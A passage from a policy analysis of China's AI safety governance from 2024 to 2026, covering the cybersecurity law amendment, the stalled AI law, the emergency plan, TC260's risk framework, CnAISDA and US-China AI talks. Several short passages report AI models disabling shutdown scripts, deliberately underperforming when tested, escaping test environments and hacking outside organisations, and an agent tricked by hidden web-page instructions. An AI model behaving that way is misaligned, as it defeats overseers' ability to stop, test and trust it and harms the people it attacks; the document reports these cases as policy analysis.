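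English summaries of the article differed in emphasis. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) presented it as being about AI's "safe and sound development". China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025) led with research funding but mentioned safety oversight further down. The Library of Congress' legal bulletin *China* (2026) described the support for research and infrastructure and the use of AI to defend networks, but left out risk monitoring and supervision. By length, the bulletin's emphasis is fair, because the article itself is mostly about helping the industry and only a small part of it covers supervision.

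Article 20 describes only actions by "the state". It does not require developers to test, report or register anything, and it does not name the agency responsible for supervision. A company therefore can't violate the article or be penalized under it.

The same amendment raised fines for failures of ordinary cybersecurity, not AI safety. According to the Library of Congress, an operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the gravest failures, ten times the old limit. For other network operators, the maximum rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million in cases such as a large data leak. An AI company that runs an online service is a network operator, so it could be fined if poor protection let thieves take its users' data, but not merely because its model turned out to be dangerous.

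Article 20 may still matter later. Zhang Yanlai, director of a law firm in Zhejiang, told Caixin Global that it gives future AI safety rules a legal foundation. Ministries need one because, under the Legislation Law, their rules may not add to a company's duties without a basis in a law or a State Council decision. Until 2026, a ministry that wanted to supervise AI safety had to rely on laws about networks, data and personal information. It can now cite a sentence about AI itself, although a court or a rival ministry could object that the sentence is too general to support a heavy duty, such as having to get a licence to train large models.

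### The general AI law that keeps receding

A single AI law would be the most obvious way to create the supervision system, and China has been discussing one for years. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace the discussion to 2020 to late 2022, when officials thought Chinese companies had largely caught up with American ones and saw little downside to strict regulation.

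In June 2023 the State Council's annual legislative plan included a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the legislature. That August a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law to show what the law might contain. The team proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of riskier kinds of AI that nobody could develop or offer without a permit. These proposals would have settled who should supervise AI and what they could forbid, which the Third Plenum later left open.

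The State Council listed the draft AI law again in 2024. Its plan for 2025 no longer mentioned a law and promised only to advance "legislative work" on the healthy development of AI. Members of the legislature kept asking for a law, but the committees that reviewed their 2025 proposals gave no meaningful news of one, according to Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

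In March 2026, an AI law was a lower priority for China's legislature than laws that the Third Plenum Decision had named. The Standing Committee's work report that month promised to *make* a law on cross-border corruption, *advance the formulation* of a law on finance, and *strengthen research* on AI legislation, in the English of CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. The first two were among the seven laws named in the Decision. The corruption law passed that November, and a law on ethnic unity, another of the seven, passed at the March session (NPC Observer, 2026). In the same Decision, the Central Committee had called for an AI safety supervision system but not for a law, and the legislature used the weakest of the three verbs for AI legislation.

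The signals became stronger on 11 May, when the State Council published a plan that promised to accelerate "comprehensive" legislation on AI (MLex, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*, 2026). The Standing Committee published a more cautious plan the same day. It listed AI among its preparatory projects, which others should research and draft, and said it would schedule a review "as circumstances allow". NPC Observer had predicted in 2024 that the Standing Committee would use these annual plans, rather than a revised five-year legislative plan, to show which of the Decision's reforms it was taking up. By that measure, the Standing Committee had taken up AI but had not committed to a vote.

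On 31 July an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, spoke of speeding up the "AI Law" by name. He also praised Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, for releasing models with around a trillion parameters, the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) reported. He called for stronger risk monitoring and for AI to remain under human direction. He wanted officials to deal with AI's effects on the economy and jobs, according to *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞. In November Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law that would form the main framework for all other AI legislation.

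Caixin pointed out the next day that China still had no national AI law. The NDRC, whose job is to promote economic growth, made both announcements. If the law were mainly about safety, the natural agency to announce it would have been the CAC, which writes most of the binding rules on AI.

### Why some Chinese lawyers prefer separate rules

*Legal Daily* (2026), a state newspaper for the legal system, published the fullest official case for waiting in July 2026, in an interview with two scholars. One of them, Zhi Zhenfeng, works at the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the academy that had produced the model law three years earlier. He wanted separate rules for separate problems first, and a single law once conditions were ripe.

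Zhi argued that AI in a hospital has little in common with AI in a bank or a car, so a single law for all of them would end up as empty principles. Narrow rules can fit each case, and China has practice in writing them quickly. Meanwhile, court cases and local experiments can show what a national law should say. He thought lawmakers should wait until they understood how the technology develops, how people use it, and how well the existing rules work.

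The 2023 generative AI rules support his point about speed. Singer and Sheehan recount that the CAC's April draft required training data and outputs to meet a standard of "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" that no developer could have met. Scholars objected in public, companies including Baidu lobbied in private, and by July the CAC had published a softer version. A national law with the same mistake would have taken far longer to fix.

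But companies also weakened a rule in three months. Zhi's argument works less well for the most capable general-purpose models than for the products built on them, because the same model can be used in a hospital, a bank and a car. If the model has learned to hide its behaviour from testers, three separate regulators may each check only the product they oversee and miss the fault all three products share.

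*Legal Daily* reported that Zhi himself wanted officials to move the requirements for registering algorithms, disclosing how they work and assessing their safety from ministry rules to a higher legal rank in due course. He argued that this would give the requirements more authority and make them easier to enforce. He also said the law did not clearly divide liability among those who develop a model, those who offer it as a service and those who use it. He expected work on these subjects to take three to five years. Counted from mid-2026, that work would end between 2029 and 2031, so even the earliest finish would only just meet the Third Plenum's deadline.

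The second scholar, Dai Xin of Peking University, thought a law should concentrate on a framework that sets out which social values the industry should take seriously, which body decides each question, and by what procedure. Such a law would be modest, but it would address who is in charge, which no text since 2024 has done.

Both men wanted legislators to leave companies room to experiment, and Zhi put support for innovation first. The change in the project's name suggests a similar priority. The State Council called it an "AI law" in 2023, but by 2026 was planning legislation on AI's "healthy development", a phrase that covers safety but doesn't name it. A law under that name could establish the supervision system or consist largely of subsidies and data rights.

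### The Fifth Plenum of October 2026

The Central Committee held its Fifth Plenum from 26 to 29 October 2026 on discipline within the Party, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The opening chapter of the plenum's decision comes closest to AI in a remark that society is rapidly becoming more digital, networked and "intelligent", according to Xinhua's Chinese text of the decision (2026). The chapter lists this among the changes that make governing harder, along with population shifts and a clash of values.

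At a briefing the next day, Huang Jianfa of the Party's Organization Department spoke of building up the Party in "emerging fields", by which he meant setting up Party branches in new kinds of companies and social organisations and among new groups of workers, rather than technology policy, as the state news site China.com.cn (2026) reported. None of this is evidence that AI safety had lost priority. A plenum on corruption and loyalty was unlikely to regulate AI models, and the NDRC renewed its promise of an AI law five days after the plenum closed.

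### What a frontier developer must now do

Article 20, AI Plus and the Fourth Plenum's recommendations do not require a Chinese company to tell the government when it is training its most capable model yet, to test whether the model can deceive people or help make a weapon, or to stop if the results are bad. The one practical change to the company's legal position came in January 2026, when the fines for failing to protect its networks went up.

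The CAC's registration and content tests apply once a company offers a model to the Chinese public, but they come from the 2023 rules on generative AI, which predate the Third Plenum's clause. Those rules exempt organisations that develop such AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover a laboratory that trains a very powerful model and uses it only internally.

Officials still have to produce the supervision system, the warning and response arrangements, the life-cycle standards and the general law. Some of these may become binding quickly, since a ministry can write a rule in months and can now cite Article 20. The only deadline the leadership has set for any of them is the Third Plenum's general deadline of 2029.

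## The emergency plan, the technical risk framework and the safety association

Since the Third Plenum, officials and scientists have supplemented China's plans and laws on AI by writing AI safety into the national emergency plan, publishing a catalogue of AI risks that they revise every September, and setting up an association to deal with foreign AI safety institutes. They worked mostly through existing bodies, and each measure's authority and the way it is run depend on who created it.

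### AI in the national emergency plan

On 25 February 2025 Xinhua published a new National Emergency Response Plan, which the Central Committee and the State Council issued jointly. It replaced arrangements from 2005 and covers floods, factory accidents, epidemics and terrorist attacks. The plan's full text mentions AI once, in a paragraph on what local governments and ministries must monitor, including the weather, earthquakes, animal diseases, food safety, unusual financial movements, network data security and, last, AI safety. Officials should pool what they learn, spot early signs of an emergency, and propose warnings and countermeasures.

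The Third Plenum may well have prompted the plan, which repeats verbatim a phrase about emergency command from the Decision's subsection on public security. The plan evidently draws on that subsection, which ends with the clause on AI safety, so its mention of AI probably comes from there too. Xi's speech asking the Politburo for monitoring, early warning and emergency response can't have prompted the plan, because he gave it two months after the plan came out.

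The plan sorts emergencies into four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies, and threats to public order such as terrorism. AI has no class of its own. Accidents include cybersecurity and data-security incidents, which the CAC coordinates. If a model broke into a hospital's network, the case would presumably go to the CAC, and if it helped someone release a pathogen, the National Health Commission would handle the outbreak. Sorting emergencies by damage helps rescuers decide whether to send engineers or doctors, but no agency is responsible for dealing with the model that caused the damage.

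In an emergency, the organisation involved must act at once to contain it and must report it truthfully to the local authorities, who may not delay, falsify or suppress the report. Governments issue warnings in four colours, from blue, the lowest, to red. After a warning, they can close off areas and suspend business, production or other operations as the law allows. A province normally takes command of a major incident, and the central leadership can set up a national command body if necessary. After the most serious incidents, investigators look into the cause and who was responsible.

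Under the plan, officials should raise the level of response decisively when an extreme event is unlikely, high-risk and outside normal experience. This instruction applies to every hazard, but it seems well suited to AI. Officials would first have to recognise such an event, though, and the plan leaves the State Council and its ministries to define the four warning colours and gives no example for AI. An official who learns that a model has started hiding its abilities from testers can't tell from the plan whether this calls for a blue warning, a red one or none. The measures also assume that the danger is in a physical place that police can seal off, such as a chemical plant, which isn't true of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

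In late 2025 the CAC's standards committee added guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Such guidelines are advisory and rank well below the emergency plan.

In March 2026, CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned users of an AI agent called OpenClaw that hidden instructions in web pages could trick it into leaking data. The agent could also misread its user's intentions or pick up malicious plug-ins. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the Ministry of State Security issued its own advice a week later, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and that the title soon passed a million views on the social network RedNote. The episode shows that the state can reach the public fast, but the warnings were about security holes in a product already in use, and they came from agencies doing much the same work as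 before.

### A yearly catalogue of what could go wrong

CNCERT also helped publish the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, probably the fullest official Chinese account of AI's risks. The main body behind it is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which works under the CAC and turns its policies into technical standards. In 2023, for example, TC260 set out how to remove sensitive political content from the data that companies use to train chatbots.

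TC260 released version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, about seven weeks after the Third Plenum Decision, and China Media Project saw it as an early sign of what the supervision system might look like. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the latest version, instead presents the series as carrying out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and doesn't mention the plenum. Both accounts could be true, since the Initiative had already called for testing and assessment by level of risk. But seven weeks is quick for such a document, so drafting may have begun before the plenum met.

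Version 1.0 of the framework divided the risks into those inherent in the technology, such as invented answers, opaque reasoning and poisoned training data, and those arising from its use, such as crime, leaks of state secrets and the disruption of traditional ideas about work and childbirth. It listed last the risk that AI might acquire resources by itself, reproduce, become self-aware and try to "compete with humans for control". The remedies also varied widely. TC260 wanted AI's reasoning to be explainable, which nobody knew how to achieve, and it advised the public to read the service agreement before using a product. China Media Project called the document a roadmap, or even a wishlist.

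Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, with contributions from state laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, wrote that the approach had changed "from a static list of risks to a full life cycle governance methodology". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, counted nearly thirty risks and found that the drafters had gone much further on catastrophic risks than in the first version. The drafters now warned that extremists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. Sheehan and Singer thought this was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably acquire knowledge with dangerous uses during training.

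An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. It calls for people to keep the final say at critical stages and for operators to have circuit breakers and a one-click means of control in "extreme situations". These controls would work on a system that its owner runs and that doesn't resist, but they would be harder to use on a model that has learned to avoid being switched off, or one running on a stranger's computer. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, still counted the passages on extreme risk among the most important changes, because they brought existential risks "into policy considerations".

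Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the CAC's annual cybersecurity week in Jinan, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported. It discusses loss of control more concretely than the 2024 version, which speculated about self-awareness. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down and carried on with the task, that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests can be trusted. Its preface also calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself, in case the speed and direction of that improvement exceed what humans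 can foresee and control.

| | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2025 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of risk | Inherent; from use | The same, plus secondary effects on society | Inherent; from use; secondary |
| Loss of control | AI might seek power and compete with humans | Humans keep the final decision; circuit breakers | Reported cases of deception and refusal to shut down |
| Open models | No real discussion | Flaws spread to later models; criminals can retrain them | Users can remove safeguards; developers can't repair every copy |
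| Notable tools | Technical and governance measures for the listed risks | Grading of risks by intelligence, use and scale | A risk management framework for AI agents |

### Open models

Anyone can download an open model and change it, and China's developers release many of the most popular ones. A flaw in a base model can pass into everything built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. Sheehan and Singer called version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these risks. TC260 said developers should assess the spread of flaws more thoroughly, a response they found unsatisfying.

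A year later TC260 described the problem more exactly. Users of an open model may remove, weaken or bypass its safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot fix every copy. TC260 also criticised closed models because outsiders can hardly check their safeguards. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) noted that Chinese developers make a similar case, promoting open models partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. Outsiders may find more faults in an open model, but they can't undo a mistaken release.

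Version 3.0 also lists prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, according to the Chinese television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The framework is not law, so these prohibitions have no penalties of their own, and people who want to remove a model's safeguards are unlikely to follow them.

### How a committee's words reached Xi, and came back

The framework helps to explain Xi's mention of AI's "inherent and secondary risks" in his Shanghai speech of July 2026, for which he gave no examples. TC260 had used "inherent" (*neisheng*) as a risk category since 2024 and added "secondary" (*yansheng*) in 2025, so Xi or his speechwriters were very probably using the committee's vocabulary. In version 3.0, inherent risks are flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Secondary risks are effects on society, culture, ethics and the environment,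 and include AI escaping human control. If Xi meant what TC260 means, he was referring to loss of control even before he named it near the end of the speech.

Two months later TC260 borrowed from Xi in turn. In the preface to its framework, it promises to look for the right answers to four "questions of the times", almost certainly the four he had opened the speech with. The framework's principle on preventing loss of control repeats his list of laws, monitoring, warning and response. The shared language shows that a committee of technical experts can supply the terms the leadership uses to discuss AI risk, even if Xi hasn't read the framework. This is better evidence of influence than a scientist's seat on an advisory body.

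### What has become of the framework

No version of the framework is legally binding. In the same television interview, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said that regulators could still use it to assess companies, so companies would do well to meet its standards beforehand. A Chinese company that needs the CAC's approval to launch its chatbot has good reason to follow this advice.

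The CAC appears to like this arrangement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC did not rush into new binding rules after those on generative AI, and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. A framework is easy to revise and can be published without first settling which ministry is in charge.

Sheehan and Singer compared the framework to the voluntary AI risk framework of the American standards agency NIST, but expected China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted an outline of the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 began looking for organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

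TC260 then turned to agents. Its new working group on AI safety met for the first time on 31 March 2026. The committee also produced a 90-page report proposing eight standards for agents, six of them priorities for the next year or two, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report is mostly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. Concordia AI saw some concern about loss of control in the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene.

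The framework has produced rules, as Sheehan and Singer expected, but the easier ones came first. Labels on synthetic videos address a concern about fake content that the CAC had before the plenum, and engineers know how to make them. A standard for detecting models that deceive their testers is much harder to write, because researchers everywhere are still working out how to detect such deception.

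How far the framework can be trusted as a guide to future rules depends partly on its main audience. Sheehan and Singer judged version 2.0 to be mainly for readers in China, although TC260 publishes the framework in English as well as Chinese and its official purpose comes from a diplomatic initiative. TC260 released that version during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was about to meet, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer thought Beijing still gave development more weight than risk, but that technical work like this might be adding some substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk of safety.

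### An institute without a laboratory

In 2024, Sheehan had listed a national AI safety institute among the signs of serious intent. China's version, CnAISDA, debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews. Chinese scientists had publicly welcomed the idea in June 2024, and some people took the Third Plenum's clause a month later as a sign that top leaders might see frontier safety as a priority. Rival groups began bidding for the role, and websites claiming to represent China's institute appeared before one existed.

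The organisers put existing institutions into a network to avoid choosing among them. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. A more surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry that has had little to do with AI. Singer and colleagues guessed that it might provide administrative support or represent industry's interests among the safety specialists.

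Tsinghua is the centre of the network, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who had both signed warnings about extreme risks, work at the university. So does Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who announced the association to the world although its website doesn't list her. Zeng Yi, who runs Beijing's municipal safety institute, is also involved. Yao had told the 2024 World AI Conference that if people did nothing about AI more powerful than themselves, "we are going to be eliminated". He and the others were concerned about AI risk before the subject became useful to Chinese diplomacy.

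In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and it did not test models. Britain, by contrast, founded its AI safety institute as a new government body with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The institute tests models itself, for example to see whether they make it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English. Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support", but it was unclear which part of the government supported it. Singer and colleagues thought it might have been the NDRC, the planning ministry that later announced the work on an AI law.

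The week before the launch, Lu Chuanying, the Tongji University scholar who wanted existential risk on the national security agenda, called for an institution to coordinate safety between government, industry and researchers. According to Concordia AI, he mentioned the American institute as a possible model. CnAISDA brings together many of the people such an institution would need, but its main task is to represent China abroad. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

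The document that CnAISDA brought to Paris also differs between its English and Chinese versions. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival, while the Chinese version proposes early warning about such systems without mentioning thresholds. People can agree on a threshold in advance and later hold each other to it, so the foreign audience received a stronger proposal. Both versions call for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating, which is more than Xi requested in his speeches.

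In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference. There the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. That October, in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) still saw obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence.

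By late 2026 Beijing had a more ambitious organisation for its AI diplomacy, the new Shanghai-based WAICO. Version 3.0 of the risk framework names WAICO as the sort of platform through which China should cooperate on AI safety, and the passage doesn't mention CnAISDA. The scientists have kept their own access to foreign colleagues. Concordia AI reported that Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Lab, took part in a Shanghai forum on frontier safety that summer alongside Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian Turing Award winner. This roughly fits the prediction by Singer and colleagues that the association would matter mainly by raising the standing of the people and institutions in it.

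### Who tests China's most capable models

CnAISDA doesn't test models, so its members and private groups do. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Lab run evaluations. Some evaluations check for answers that would harm China's image, and others check for advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear. "AI safety evaluation" can therefore mean very different things in China, and the number of evaluations is a poor measure of how well anyone understands the severe risks.

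ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that CAICT opened its 2026 round of evaluations by inviting companies to register. A company with a worrying model can presumably stay away. A major state-affiliated think tank, very probably CAICT, had also tested coding models in late 2025 and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In a separate report, the think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Within a year, TC260 was citing cases of models that had refused to shut down.

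Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have also signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance. In April 2025, Alibaba described its adversarial testing, content filters and compliance with Chinese rules, but Concordia AI found no discussion of catastrophic risks. There were signs of more caution by the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI reported in its briefings that the model GLM-5.3 had a staged release, ByteDance had a new safety department, and Moonshot's Kimi had limits on its hacking abilities. These measures are voluntary, and companies could drop them if a competitor gained an advantage by going without them.

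Concordia AI, which published the latest edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* in July 2026, also tests frontier models. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated, even though the Chinese leadership has asked for AI to remain under human control. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

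The emergency plan, the risk framework and CnAISDA fall well short of the supervision system that the Third Plenum called for, because they don't work together. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that an unreleased model behaves differently when it notices it is being tested. Its engineers could look up the problem in version 3.0 of the risk framework, where TC260 describes it well, but the framework doesn't oblige them to tell anyone. The emergency plan requires reporting only once there is an emergency, and a strange test result isn't one. CnAISDA could discuss the danger with foreign scientists if the laboratory chose to share it.

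The risk-grading standard that TC260 began to organise in September 2025 could link some of these measures. It is supposed to grade AI systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely they are used. If there were also tests to assign models to grades, the State Council could decide which results should trigger a warning under the emergency plan and which agency must act on it. Someone would still have to make the tests compulsory, both before a model is released and for models that a company keeps for its own use.

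## What Xi agreed with US presidents, and why Beijing rejected a slowdown

China's domestic measures apply, at most, to its own laboratories. Many of the strongest models come from the United States, and Xi has discussed AI with two American presidents. Those talks have so far produced a sentence about nuclear weapons, a government dialogue and a promise to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of these is a treaty, and either side could drop them without breaking any law.

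| Meeting | Undertaking on AI | Form | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and Biden, Lima, 16 November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each side's summary of the meeting | No published way of checking |
| Xi and Trump, Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will open a dialogue on AI | Announcement after the summit | A first round in New York on 20 September |
| Xi and Trump, Washington, 24 September 2026 | The dialogue continues, and a new channel will deal with AI incidents | Each side's list of outcomes | Another round due in November |
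| Xi and Trump, Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Nothing specific | Xinhua's report of the meeting | An "action plan" for relations in general |

### The nuclear sentence

Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima during the 2024 Asia-Pacific summit. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's summary included the same point. They also agreed that their armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly.

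The wording Biden and Xi agreed in Lima covers only the decision to fire. AI could be involved in many earlier steps, such as searching satellite and radar data for signs of an attack or proposing targets. If a system misidentified something harmless as incoming missiles, and a leader with ten minutes to respond believed the warning and fired, a human would still have made the decision, so nobody would have broken the Lima undertaking. The United States had promised more on its own in 2022, when its Nuclear Posture Review kept a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision.

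The two leaders did not define human control either, so an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends, with no time to question it, might count. They also gave no means of verification. Verification would be very hard because an inspector would have to examine the software that runs each country's nuclear command, which is among its most closely guarded secrets.

Neither leader gave up much by making this promise, since neither had proposed letting a machine launch missiles. But it gives later negotiators a text that Xi has personally accepted, and getting it took some effort. Julian Gewirtz, formerly senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the idea of discussing AI safety a "cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about American export controls. They became willing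 to discuss AI safety, he said, once they saw that the world expected the two powers to lead and that there was little downside for China.

Talks between officials in Geneva had gone badly earlier in 2024. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would loosen its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

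### A dialogue on AI inside the trade talks

The Trump administration was at first not interested in reviving the talks. Gewirtz said that senior officials, including Vice President JD Vance, openly mocked AI safety. He thought they began to take it more seriously in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic began briefing on Mythos, a model that found software flaws experts had missed for decades. Sheehan, in the same conversation, said he had heard conflicting accounts of the Chinese reaction, with some officials treating Mythos as one more cybersecurity problem and others seeming shaken. It seemed to him that the Americans were the ones pushing to discuss AI safety.

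Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and after the summit the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which introduced a collection of specialists' views, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. The summit also created a Board of Trade, but only for "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* noted that this left AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

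By late July the dialogue had still not taken place. In September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, noted a report denying that the AI discussion would happen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side, then said he was willing to discuss risks the two countries share (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

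The dialogue took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence, at the end of a short report on trade. Bessent described the talks as successful (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026) and said that officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026).

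On 24 September a commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, called the talks the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They were the first only under that mechanism, since officials had already met in Geneva in 2024. The trade mechanism also explains why all three officials named in the Chinese reports deal with trade and finance. Neither report mentions a scientist or an AI safety specialist, though at least one side had brought some to Geneva.

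Including AI in the trade talks helps because the talks involve senior leaders and take place regularly. But the same people are also bargaining over tariffs and other trade disputes, so one side could easily offer slightly more on AI safety in exchange for more chips.

### What the Washington summit produced

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. The two governments did not issue a joint text on AI. The White House published the American terms in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's foreign ministry published the Chinese terms in a release, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

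The two versions are close. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), quoting the fact sheet, reports that the countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". They also agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), which summarises China's release, includes the same dialogue and channel and puts the next round in November.

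The main difference is the name, because the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while Xinhua kept "AI" throughout. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. Trump uses it for AI in general because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The American title therefore doesn't mean that the two presidents set up talks about superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

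The incident channel is the more practical of the two measures, and some commentators have likened it to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November Bessent had said that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

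In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's victims included Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. If such a model attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing would want to know quickly that the attacker was a runaway program and not the American government. For a warning to arrive in time, the company must notice what has happened and tell its own government, which must then decide to admit it to a rival. China would have trouble with the company's report to government, because its national emergency plan gives officials no example of what counts as an AI emergency.

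A channel is also useless if nobody answers. The Pentagon said China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In September 2026, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua listed this agreement separately from the eight outcomes.

Outside assessments of the summit were restrained. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed the AI dialogue among the summit's results and technology competition among the unresolved issues. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, as saying that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could help the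 two countries' new stability last.

### Shenzhen in November

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had used the same wording in his July keynote in Shanghai. Xinhua reported no reply from Trump on the subject. The same day, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

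Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the second round of the dialogue was still pending. Yonhap had guessed that the "next exchange" might be the presidents' conversation. If so, the public has seen only one sentence of it, from Xi. China's phrase "next round" suggests a separate meeting of officials, but Xinhua's report from Shenzhen doesn't mention one. On 23 November the Brookings Institution held a public discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were taking the dialogue and the channel forward.

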